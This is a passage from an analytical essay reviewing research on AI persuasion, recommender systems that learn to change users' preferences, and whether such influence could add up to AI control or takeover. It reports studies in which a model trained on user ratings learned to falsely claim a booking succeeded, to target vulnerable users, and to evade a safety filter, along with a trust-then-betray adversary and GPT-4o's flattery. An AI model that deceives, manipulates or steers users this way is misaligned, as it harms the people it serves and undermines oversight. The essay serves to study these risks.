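The two teams are closer on whether an AI can persuade people better by tailoring its arguments to each person, as many fear. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring, including training models on people's attitudes, age, gender and party. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than one point. But the models were talking to strangers, so these results are weak evidence about an assistant that has two years of someone's private messages in its memory.

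The model was most persuasive when it gave many facts. The researchers tried eight prompts, and the one that told the model to give facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts based on storytelling, moral appeals or sympathetic listening did less well, and some did worse than the plain instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

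The team also tested the speechwriter idea by training a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, they had a chatbot draft at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised a small open-source model from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of GPT-4o released the previous summer, so a group with little money could build a good persuader. The same method added only 0.6 points to the leading commercial models.

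The most persuasive settings also tended to produce the least accurate claims. Overall, about 81% of claims were mostly accurate. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The researchers estimate that a model with every setting chosen for maximum persuasion would move people 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

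However, the false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. This suggests that an assistant could persuade people about as well by carefully choosing only true statements, in which case fact-checkers would find nothing wrong with any single sentence.

Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether dialogues with AI could persuade people about candidates instead of issues, in experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Berkman Klein Center's *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) quotes their conclusion that such dialogues "can meaningfully change voter attitudes and voting intentions". Facts about policy again persuaded people more than talk about the candidates' characters, according to a Japanese press release from Nature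 Asia (2025). In all three countries, the models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful.

### Against champion debaters

To test whether AI is more persuasive than skilled humans, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited people who were good at arguing and paid them to win. They held an online tournament among 1,154 members of the public and kept roughly the top tenth. They also hired 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. In a later round they added 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically tried to persuade people in about 10,000 conversations during their careers. The top prize in each group was £1,000.

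Humans and models argued for the same positions on British policy in typed conversations, and nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a human or a model. The researchers measured each shift in opinion against a chat about a non-political topic.

| Persuader | Shift towards the assigned position (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
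| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to the debaters' speed and length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about a point, which could be due to chance. None of the 275 people tested in the first two rounds was reliably better than the AI.

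The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI apparently had no insight into people that the debaters lacked. The researchers had also disabled copying and pasting, so the debaters had to type every answer. A campaign office with a file of prepared replies might do better than these debaters did, and so might a debater who could speak.

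Changing a survey answer requires no sacrifice, so the team also tested whether people would give up money. Participants talked either to the AI or to one of 18 canvassers from the same firm, which had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence, roughly three times as much. Donating is a real action, but the money was a small bonus that the study had provided.

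In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, mostly about ten months after the political conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

### How much stronger persuasion could get

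On this evidence, a current model can beat an expert stranger in a short typed argument. Taking over through persuasion would probably require much more. There are several levels of persuasive ability above this one, each less plausible than the last.

Ordinary persuasion involves more than argument. A car dealer can offer a test drive, an employer can offer a salary, and a friend can be hurt by a refusal. A model with no money or social standing has none of these, so outside debates it may often persuade less well than a mediocre dealer. But few people practise persuasion much, while a model has learned from an enormous record of other people's attempts.

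The most charismatic humans have persuaded followers to give their lives to a cause, so this level of persuasion is possible for some people. But their success depended heavily on circumstances. Rasputin influenced the last tsar of Russia and his wife largely because they believed he could heal their sick son, and he had no such influence over the nobles who murdered him. A model might gain similar standing in a more ordinary way, by giving someone excellent advice for years or by running a company unusually well.

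A model as persuasive as one of these leaders could also talk to millions of people at once and adapt its case to each of them. This looks like the most plausible way to surpass every human persuader, because it requires only more copies of the same system. However, tailoring produced only a tiny gain in the 2025 experiments, which suggests that adapting the case to each person may not help much. Talking to millions of people also requires access to them, which governments and companies can restrict.

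Some people imagine that an AI's words could work more like hypnosis and make a person act wholly out of character. Human hypnosis is weak evidence for this, since it seems to require a willing subject and doesn't make people do just anything. The most extreme possibility is that an AI could control someone's behaviour completely. One argument for this is that every action a person can take corresponds to some state of the brain, and researchers can already construct inputs that make an artificial neural network give a chosen wrong answer. But they find those inputs most easily when they can inspect the whole network, and nobody can inspect a living brain that way or set its state precisely through text. The economist Bryan Caplan has said that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself. He is probably right about ten words, but an assistant that someone consults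 every day can use far more.

### Time and trust

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes argued that people evolved among others who wanted to manipulate them, so a short talk with a stranger shouldn't easily change anything important. Spouses and close friends probably have much more influence, because they spend years with a person. People have limited time for each other, but an AI companion or assistant is always available. It could have a large effect on someone's opinions even if it were no more eloquent than a charming, opinionated spouse.

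Barnes described how an assistant might gain control over what a user sees. It gives correct answers about everyday things, which the user can check. He comes to trust it on questions he can't check, and starts asking it instead of his friends. Eventually he lets it summarise the news for him. By then its control is at least as thorough as a feed's, and he chose this because the assistant had been useful.

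She gave a 30% chance that such an assistant would be technically possible at least a year before AI could make long-range strategic plans, and the same chance for a companion with as much influence as a spouse. She gave a 15% chance for a system that could get half of all people to trust it over other sources, even after a warning that it might lie. She called these numbers "very made-up". She also thought the whole problem was perhaps ten times smaller than the standard danger from misaligned AI.

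Some evidence on trust comes from real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for ones that might distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem was distortion of reality, such as confirming a delusion, which appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations. About one in 2,100 showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. In about one in 5,600, the user seemed to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it.

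Even at these rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of possible distortion among them. Milder problems were much more common on personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

The figures are rough and could be too high or too low. People who regret following advice may never return to say so, which would make the counts of actual harm too low. Claude did the sorting, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Two of the four researchers did the work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

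The users in these conversations had mostly asked for the responses they got, such as confirmation that an ex-partner was a narcissist or that strangers were watching them, and scripts to send. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated such conversations more highly than average. This is some evidence that people will hand decisions to an assistant, which Barnes's argument depends on. But Claude mostly reinforced what each person already believed, so the conversations influenced people in different directions rather than toward a common aim.

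### Finding an audience

In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to engage with an argument. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), evidence that AI manipulation works in real-world settings is still limited, and some theoretical work and simulations suggest that the cost of distribution and the difficulty of persuading people will limit its impact.

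In the 2025 British experiments, people could collect their fee after two exchanges but stayed for an average of seven, so payment doesn't fully explain why they kept talking. They had still come for the money, though, and a political campaign has to find people who will talk without being paid.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates what that costs. In one experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay lower college fees by about 13 points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. The researchers then spent about $200 on Meta ads inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and got 55 conversations. If one conversation in twenty wins a lasting supporter, each supporter costs $74. Paying people to take part lowered that to between $48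 and $53. The researchers estimated that ordinary video ads cost $100 per supporter.

That comparison depends almost entirely on a guess about how much of a video ad's effect in a survey would remain in real life, where people barely watch the ads. Chen and her colleagues asked 12 experts, whose median answer was 14%. To be cautious, the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, and assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole effect. With the median answer, video ads would cost only about $7 per supporter, and the chatbot would be far more expensive.

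The prompts are a likely reason this chatbot only matched a video while later models beat champion debaters. Chen's team told the chatbot to build rapport and show compassion, an approach that did poorly in the British experiments. It typically wrote about 260 words in a whole conversation, less than the 2026 models wrote in a single reply.

Reach was an even bigger problem than cost. More than 8,000 people saw the version of the ad that offered payment, but only 73 of them exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimated that showing the ad to half of all American adults would win about 57,000 votes. This is a strong objection to the idea that an outside group could win a country over with chatbots. The objection is much weaker for a company whose assistant already has hundreds of millions of users, or for a misaligned model inside that assistant. But those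 users mostly come for help with other things, such as recipes or spreadsheets, so the persuasion would have to fit inside those answers, and nobody has measured how well that works.

Fading is a problem for any persuader. About two fifths of the effect was left after a month in both the British and the American experiments, and about a seventh after ten months in the 2026 follow-up. Barnes replied that an assistant doesn't need to change anyone permanently if they come back before the effect wears off. Daily users would come back in time, but we don't know whether repeated conversations build on each other or whether people get used to them. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as an open question.

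People can also ask another assistant. If one company's model argued for a war, a rival's could give the case against it. None of the large experiments described here tested what happens when two models try to persuade the same person. But most people who trust one assistant probably won't check every answer with a second. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides of a dispute rely on the same few models, the companies that make them gain power by deciding what the models will argue for.

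Suspicion may be a better protection than a second opinion. Labelling a message as AI-written seems to make little difference, and in Chen's experiment the chatbot was just as persuasive when it identified itself as an AI. Persuasiveness falls more when people believe the AI takes sides. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers varied how partisan ChatGPT appeared before it tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and it persuaded them less when they thought it was biased. ChatGPT was arguing for what most economists believe, so suspicion can also stop people learning from an honest assistant.

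## Whether a system would learn to steer people without being told to

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the models what to argue for. Premise 2 is about a system whose makers ask only for a high score. During training, it learns to raise the score by changing people, though nobody told it to.

Stuart Russell argues that a social feed designed to maximise clicks learns to change people's preferences, rather than just showing them what they like. In a passage of *Human Compatible* quoted in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, he says the feed does this to make people easier to predict, because it can more reliably find something that a predictable person will click. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. According to Computing's *Social media*, he said in his BBC Reith Lectures that the algorithm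 learns to modify its environment, "in this case, the user's mind".

Russell could be right that changing people would pay and still be wrong that real feeds have learned to do it.

### When changing people raises the score

Suppose a video app can show a man only cooking videos or snooker videos. He clicks on half of the cooking videos, however many the app shows him. Snooker bores him a little at first, so he clicks on 40% of the snooker videos. After five of them he becomes a fan, and from then on he clicks on 90%.

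| Videos shown | Expected clicks if all are cooking | Expected clicks if all are snooker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 15.5 |

Snooker is ahead from the seventh video on. A system that counts clicks over the next six videos or fewer will always choose cooking. One that counts seven or more will choose snooker, despite five poor results at first, because the viewer becomes a fan. It will do this even though its designers asked only for clicks.

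Engineers usually set how far ahead a system looks with a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1. A click *t* videos from now counts as γ to the power *t* of a click now, and the system maximises the expected total:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here *r* is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. If the app goes on showing videos indefinitely, snooker beats cooking when

$$0.4 + 0.5\,\gamma^{5} > 0.5$$

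which means that γ must be above about 0.72. In other words, steering pays as soon as a click five videos away is worth more than a fifth of a click now. That isn't much foresight.

The result depends on the invented numbers. If fans clicked 55% of the time instead of 90%, snooker would need 16 videos to overtake cooking. If snooker never turned anyone into a fan, it wouldn't be worth showing, however far ahead the system planned.

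A short-sighted system can also turn the man into a snooker fan by accident and benefit from the change, even though it has no incentive to change him. Recommenders often try out items to see whether a user likes them. If the app happened to try five snooker videos, he would become a fan, and a system that counts only the next click would then show him snooker every time.

In reinforcement learning, the environment is everything outside the system that its actions can affect, which for a feed includes the user. Each recommendation can produce a click now and also change the tastes that determine later clicks. The total above counts a click the same whether the app got it by learning what the man likes or by changing what he likes.

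### The route from a recommendation to a later click

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) sets this out as a causal diagram, with arrows from each thing to whatever it affects. In the simplest diagram of a feed, the system has a record of the user's past clicks and picks a recommendation. The user's response changes the record, and that change determines the reward.

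They use a thought experiment to show that something is missing. Alice and Bob are students who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The system has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about the national government. The diagram therefore needs a variable for opinions and interests that the record doesn't capture, which Kasirzadeh and Evans call θ. Since reading can change people's interests, it also needs an arrow from each recommendation to the user's later θ. This opens a route to reward that goes through the user's mind:

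$$\text{recommendation} \rightarrow \theta \rightarrow \text{later clicks} \rightarrow \text{reward}$$

If the system can get more reward by influencing θ, it could learn to do so, which Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering. To decide whether it has, they imagine giving the system the same training in a world where recommendations don't affect anyone's opinions. If the system trained in that world would make a different recommendation in some situation, the original system is exploiting its influence on people.

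Under this definition, a feed full of extreme politics is not evidence that a system is radicalising people for profit. Extreme posts also get clicks immediately, so a system that counted only the next click might show the same posts. Nobody can run the comparison with real users, because nobody can stop what people read from affecting their opinions, so Kasirzadeh and Evans ran a simulation instead.

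Their recommender made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. It used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total reward each action will lead to in each situation. They trained it on five users, from strongly left to strongly right, and built one rule into the simulation, that seeing a post from the opposing side made a user more likely to click on posts from his own.

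With left-leaning users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked. It then switched to left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often than they would have at the start. It did the reverse with right-leaning users, and showed the centrist, whom the rule didn't affect, what he already liked. It also used the strategy on simulated users it had not been trained on.

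So an ordinary learning method found a fairly devious plan that nobody had programmed, but Kasirzadeh and Evans had written the rule that made the plan work. They based the rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can make people more polarised, and they admit their version is greatly simplified. When researchers showed real Facebook users more posts from the other side for three months in 2020, the users' attitudes didn't change. If a recommender had tried the same plan on those users, a quarter of its recommendations might have been wasted.

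The plan also earned very little extra reward, even in the simulation. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to whichever source had done best, earned about as much. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because training kept producing the harmful strategy when a mostly harmless one was nearly as good. But it also suggests that a company might sometimes give up steering while losing very little.

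### Incentives that training can uncover

Building systems that count only the next click might prevent all this. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this idea in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would raise the score, and "hidden" if the system wouldn't learn that behaviour even with unlimited training. The incentive to create snooker fans is present for any app that shows the man enough videos, but counting only the next click is supposed to keep it hidden.

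The test is a game that a program plays against its past self. In each round it can cooperate or defect. Defecting adds half a point to its score in that round but takes away a full point in the next. A program that counts only the current round's points should therefore defect every time, and with ordinary training the programs almost always did.

Krueger and colleagues then added a common technique called population-based training. It trains many copies of a program side by side and, at intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each program was still trained to maximize only its score in the current round, but with large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. Cooperating in one round raised a program's scores in later rounds, so programs that happened to have cooperated earlier had higher scores when the procedure compared them, and it copied them.

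A version of Q-learning that counted only the current round also failed the test in three of five runs, even without any copying. In those runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. It had mostly repeated its previous choice, so the benefit of the earlier choice looked like a benefit of the present one.

The researchers also built a toy news site to test whether this could happen with recommendations. Showing a simulated reader an article increased her interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw came back less often. With population-based training, recommenders became accurate sooner, but they also changed readers' interests more and changed the mix of readers faster. A site can make its audience more predictable without changing anyone's interests, just by changing who visits, if it bores the unpredictable readers until they leave.

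Krueger and colleagues stress that they designed this site so that any recommender would change its readers to some extent. They found that changing the training method can increase the effect while the official goal stays the same. This matters outside the laboratory because companies also choose between versions of their software. If a company tries two feeds for a month and keeps the one that more people return to, it is selecting for effects over a month, even if both feeds count only the next click. But choosing between two versions is much weaker selection than repeatedly copying the best of many, so it would probably uncover such incentives more slowly.

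### Steering real people in simple games

The users in these studies were simulated with a few lines of code. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tried learned steering on real people, who played three simple games through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

Training the program that would steer people, called the adversary, directly on people would have taken far too many rounds. The researchers instead trained a neural network to imitate human players by predicting their choices. They used records of people playing each game without the adversary, taking the data for one game from an earlier study and collecting their own for the other two. They then trained the adversary on this imitation player by reinforcement learning before testing it with real people.

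In one game, the player repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if the chosen square paid out. The adversary decided before each choice which squares would pay, but it had to give each square exactly 25 payouts over the game, so neither was better overall. Its aim was to make people prefer a particular square, and the 157 players chose that square 70% of the time on average. It did this mostly by assigning the other square's payouts to rounds when the player was unlikely to choose it. The players therefore saw a biased sample of the payouts, much like a reader whose feed shows only one side's successes.

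In another game, players had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could choose only when the rare shape appeared, and it got no information about how each player was doing. Players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare shape appeared at random.

The adversaries in these games received reward for the steering itself, so the results show that a program can learn to steer people, but not that it would do so without being told to. The remaining game comes closer to premise 2. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could send any part of it to the adversary. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the adversary chose how much to return. One version of the adversary earned reward only for the money it kept. It learned to make generous repayments early on, which encouraged people to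 send more, then cut the repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Nobody had told it to gain people's trust or to betray it, but it learned to do both because that brought in more money.

Another version was rewarded for ending with equal shares, and it left people with more equal earnings than the selfish version did. So the method can also steer people towards fair outcomes.

The adversary was less successful with people than with their imitation, which chose the target square 76% of the time. It also needed a good model of the kind of player it faced. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained an adversary on a Q-learning program and then set it against the imitation of human players, the imitation chose the target only 58% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Real feeds have much more data about people than this adversary had, but their users also have much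 more information than the players, who couldn't ask a friend which square was rewarded more often.

### Language models that learn from users' ratings

A language model has a similar opportunity when its makers train it on users' ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to play the users and rate each reply thumbs up or thumbs down. They started with a small Meta model that had already had safety training and repeatedly adjusted it towards replies that got a thumbs up.

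In one setting, a user asked the model to book a trip, but the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error brought bad ratings. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. In another setting, users were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation gave those who tried it a good experience, and they gave better ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks.

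A third setting resembled therapy. Users said they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them, so the model learned to encourage them. Most real people in therapy presumably wouldn't reward this, so the researchers repeated the training with such users in a small minority. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from the background information it received and to encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

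Williams and colleagues report that the model learned to target vulnerable users, whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Those descriptions may have helped the model identify them, but it also learned to target them when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

People often find this result the most alarming, and it does show that ordinary training can produce harm aimed at a small minority. It is less clearly a case of steering, because the vulnerable users already wanted to take drugs or steal, and the model got its reward by agreeing with them. The model did change what users wanted or did in the booking and smoking settings, but there the researchers assumed that every user would respond in the same exploitable way, and they call the smoking setting unrealistic. There was no setting in which the model both changed what people wanted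 and targeted only a few of them.

The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, sometimes while planning to deceive the user. A model can therefore learn to manipulate people without stating that it intends to harm them. Williams and colleagues warn, however, that this reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its replies.

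They didn't test real users, partly because the experiment would have been unethical. They point instead to work by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human ratings made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. A related problem has also occurred in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the reward that had limited flattery. This is good evidence that users' ratings can push a model in a direction its makers don't want, but not that the model had learned to change people so that they would rate it more highly.

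### Whether real feeds do this

The usual objection to Russell's claim is that real recommenders don't optimize far enough ahead. For example, X ranks posts by a weighted sum of predicted reactions, and that sum doesn't include the chance that a post will help turn someone into a fan next month.

This objection was more persuasive ten years ago. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes long-term engagement as a growing aim of the industry and mentions work by YouTube and Meta on reinforcement learning. Pinterest, a site for collecting pictures and ideas, has moved partly in this direction. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), by Pinterest engineers, describes rewards based on what users do later, including longer and deeper sessions. These rewards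 improved engagement and retention in live tests, and the company now uses the method in several parts of its service.

One of Pinterest's rewards is for getting people to use the site for things outside their established interests. For example, someone who came for recipes might start planning a garden. The company chose to reward this change in the user, though few people would call it sinister. The rewards enter the ranking as extra predictions about individual items, which is very different from planning a sequence of items.

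There is very little direct evidence that any real feed has learned to change people because doing so furthers its objective. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The shift in opinions on X may have been only a by-product of the competition for attention. It would count as steering in the sense of premise 2 only if the system chose posts because they would shift opinions.

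The simulations can't fill this gap, because the researchers designed the simulated users to be easy to change. Carroll and colleagues say they picked a set-up in which a far-sighted recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate people. The studies do show that if a way of changing people brings more reward, common training methods can find it without anyone's help. They can't show whether real people can be changed in ways that bring more reward.

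Even if steering people does lead to more clicks, a system may have difficulty learning this. Seven weeks of X's algorithm had only a small effect on opinions, and a keen user could see thousands of posts in that time. To learn that a post in the first week led to extra clicks in the seventh, a system would have to separate that post's effect from those of all the others. Learning over long horizons is also technically difficult. When Williams and colleagues trained their model to optimise for outcomes up to ten steps ahead instead of one or two, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. They expect better methods to remove this obstacle. A platform with a billion users also has far more data than any of these experiments had, and engineers are already working on long-horizon training for reasons unrelated to feeds.

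### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a short horizon. In the snooker example, the app would lose 5.5 of its 15.5 clicks, which is why companies keep trying to look further ahead. A short horizon also gives up good long-term effects, such as introducing people to difficult music they come to love. And it isn't fully reliable, since the programs described earlier still learned to cooperate with their future selves. Much of the harm in Williams's experiments came from training on a single reply, the shortest possible horizon.

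Krueger and colleagues tried to make short horizons more secure by moving each program to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another program would benefit from anything it had set up. This largely fixed the problem in their simple tests but worked poorly on the toy news site.

Another approach is to let the system look ahead but penalise it for changing people. Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to do this before a recommender goes live. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, and use it to predict how people's preferences would develop under the new recommender. They then compare this with how preferences would develop if people saw items at random, which stands in for having no recommender at all. The penalised recommender tries to raise a combined score:

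$$r(u_t) + r(u_0) + r(u_t^{\text{random}})$$

The first term measures how much the recommendations appeal to users as they are now. The second measures how much the same recommendations would have appealed to those users at the start, and the third how much they would appeal to those users now if the users had seen random items over the same period. A recommender that changes people's tastes scores high on the first term and low on the other two.

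Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences drifted towards whatever was easiest to satisfy.

| Recommender | Engagement by users' current tastes | Value of the same items by their original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

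Without a penalty, the far-sighted recommender got the most engagement from its users, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original tastes. The short-sighted recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less far. The penalty prevented most of this and reduced the far-sighted recommender's engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though a company that depends on advertising would probably consider it large.

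The penalty also applies to harmless changes. A teenager who discovers astronomy through a feed has moved away from her original tastes, and from those she would have developed with random posts. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution. To apply the penalty, a company would also have to infer people's preferences from their clicks, which is difficult because the same click can mean that someone is interested in politics or that a friend is in the photograph.

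A more ambitious idea is to remove the system's incentive to change the user while leaving it free to pursue reward in other ways. In the snooker example, the app would score each plan as if the man's tastes stayed the same. Twenty snooker videos would then be worth 8 clicks instead of 15.5, so it would choose cooking. Krueger and colleagues distinguish a system with no incentive to change people from one with an incentive to keep them the same. Penalising change could produce the second kind, which might try to stop people from changing their minds after hearing a good argument.

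But an objective like this needs a model of what the user would want if the system had no influence on him. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics for reasons unconnected with the feed. If the system keeps using its old model of him, it will show him too little politics. If it updates the model from his clicks, the model will include the influence it was supposed to ignore, because the system's own recommendations caused some of those clicks. Nobody knows how to reliably separate those clicks from the rest. The system could also still change people by accident, since it would ignore its effect on them rather than avoid it.

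Williams and colleagues tried removing bad examples from a language model's training data by having a second model filter out harmful conversations. This often helped, but in the booking setting the first model stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage people from travelling instead, which the second model was less likely to catch. Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up three quarters of the data, but it did improve the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A company relying on those tests might wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

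All the remedies except the short horizon require somebody to decide which changes in people are acceptable. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that this decision can't be avoided, because people form many of their preferences by interacting with tools, media and other people. They think designers should aim for changes that people would endorse on reflection, instead of treating preferences as fixed and trying to satisfy them. That seems partly right, but someone who has become a snooker fan will probably endorse the change. The test works best when people regret the change, as many do with gambling.

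### From clicks to power

A recommender that creates snooker fans is not seeking power. Krueger and colleagues connect their work to Bostrom's broader worry that advanced systems will have incentives to influence the world, but none of these experiments tests whether a system that learns to change people's interests would also learn to seek power.

Even a feed that maximises clicks may have an incentive to gain power, because over the next ten years it would collect more clicks if no government restricted it and no engineer switched it off. But this incentive is very hard for the feed to discover. Training rewards what has worked before, and no feed has changed a law through its rankings and then received more clicks. A feed's data consist of users, posts and reactions, so it has no way of representing what a law is.

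A language model, by contrast, is trained on text about laws, elections and engineers, so it could work out a plan to influence them without ever having tried one. It would still need a goal that power would help it achieve, and training on users' ratings doesn't obviously give it one. That training rewards pleasing one person within a reply or two, whereas seeking power often requires displeasing people now for a much later gain. The model would also have to push users in the same direction across millions of conversations. Rewarding it for each user's approval encourages it to tell different users different things, because a reply that pleases a socialist will often annoy a conservative.

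Gaining control would usually also require deeper changes in people than getting clicks does. Kanwal and Tran distinguish short-term wants from practical goals, from commitments that form part of a person's identity, and from lasting values. Clicks mostly reflect short-term wants. A man who watches more snooker has changed little about himself, but a civil servant who hands her department's decisions to an AI against her colleagues' advice may have changed her mind about what her job is for.

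A human owner could supply the missing aim by rewarding the system for votes instead of clicks. The snooker calculation would work the same way, but the system would have much less data to learn from. An app can record within seconds whether someone has clicked, but elections are years apart, and where the ballot is secret, the app has no record of how any particular user voted.

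## Whether small influences can add up to control

An owner who rewards a system for votes still needs its small influences on people to produce the chosen result. Under Premise 3, they could, because many small effects in the same direction would add up. But the effects might instead fade, cancel out or be outweighed by the other things that change people's minds.

Control requires measuring results and correcting for them, as a thermostat does. It repeatedly compares a room's temperature with a target and switches the heater on or off. It doesn't need to forecast the weather, because if someone opens a window and the room cools, it detects the drop and turns the heater on. A heater without a thermostat also influences the room, but the final temperature depends on the weather and on whether anyone opens a window.

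Even a perfect thermostat can't keep a room warm if the heater is too weak. Chin and colleagues give the example of an office that should stay within two degrees of 20°C, where the equipment must be able to offset the temperature outside. They also don't count an outcome as controlled if it would have happened anyway, so an AI that urged a country to build data centres its companies had already ordered would not have controlled that outcome. Nor do they count luck, so a system that backs the winner of a close election half the time would not qualify.

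Some social theorists doubt that anyone can control a society in this sense. Chin and colleagues cite two of them, Watson and Brezovec, who compare political systems to "turbulent ecologies" that outsiders can disturb but not command. Chin's team reply that someone has imperfect but meaningful control if they watch how a system responds and intervene in ways that reliably bring about what they want. The disagreement is then about how reliable the interventions are.

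### A person in place of the room

*AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) applies the thermostat diagram to a person wearing augmented reality glasses or a headset, which add computer-generated sights and sounds to the wearer's surroundings. A paying sponsor sets the target, such as getting the wearer to buy a particular car. Cameras, microphones and eye trackers replace the thermometer, and a generative AI replaces the heater. The AI tries to influence the wearer, detects the reaction, adjusts its approach and tries again.

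Rosenberg imagines a man in a coffeehouse who is thinking of buying a car. While he looks away, his glasses add a couple to the next table who look like ordinary customers. As they chat, the system monitors his gaze and pupils until it detects that he is listening. Then the couple say how happy they are with their new car. They talk about performance if he pays more attention when they mention the engine, and they stop discussing the sound system if it bores him. He says nothing during all this, and he may never learn that the system was adapting the conversation to his reactions.

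This is an argument about what such glasses could do, not a report of an experiment. It also doesn't address an important way people differ from rooms. A thermometer measures exactly what the homeowner cares about, but a man's pupils show only that something has caught his attention, not whether he will buy a car.

The closest tests so far have had mixed results. In the British persuasion experiments, choosing each reply from at least a dozen drafts by its predicted effect made the leading models only 0.6 points more persuasive. The program that steered players towards one of two squares was much more successful, but it controlled everything they could learn about the squares.

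### The arithmetic of an election

Suppose a platform reaches 40% of voters and gets one in a hundred of them to switch from one candidate to the other. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so it counts twice in the margin:

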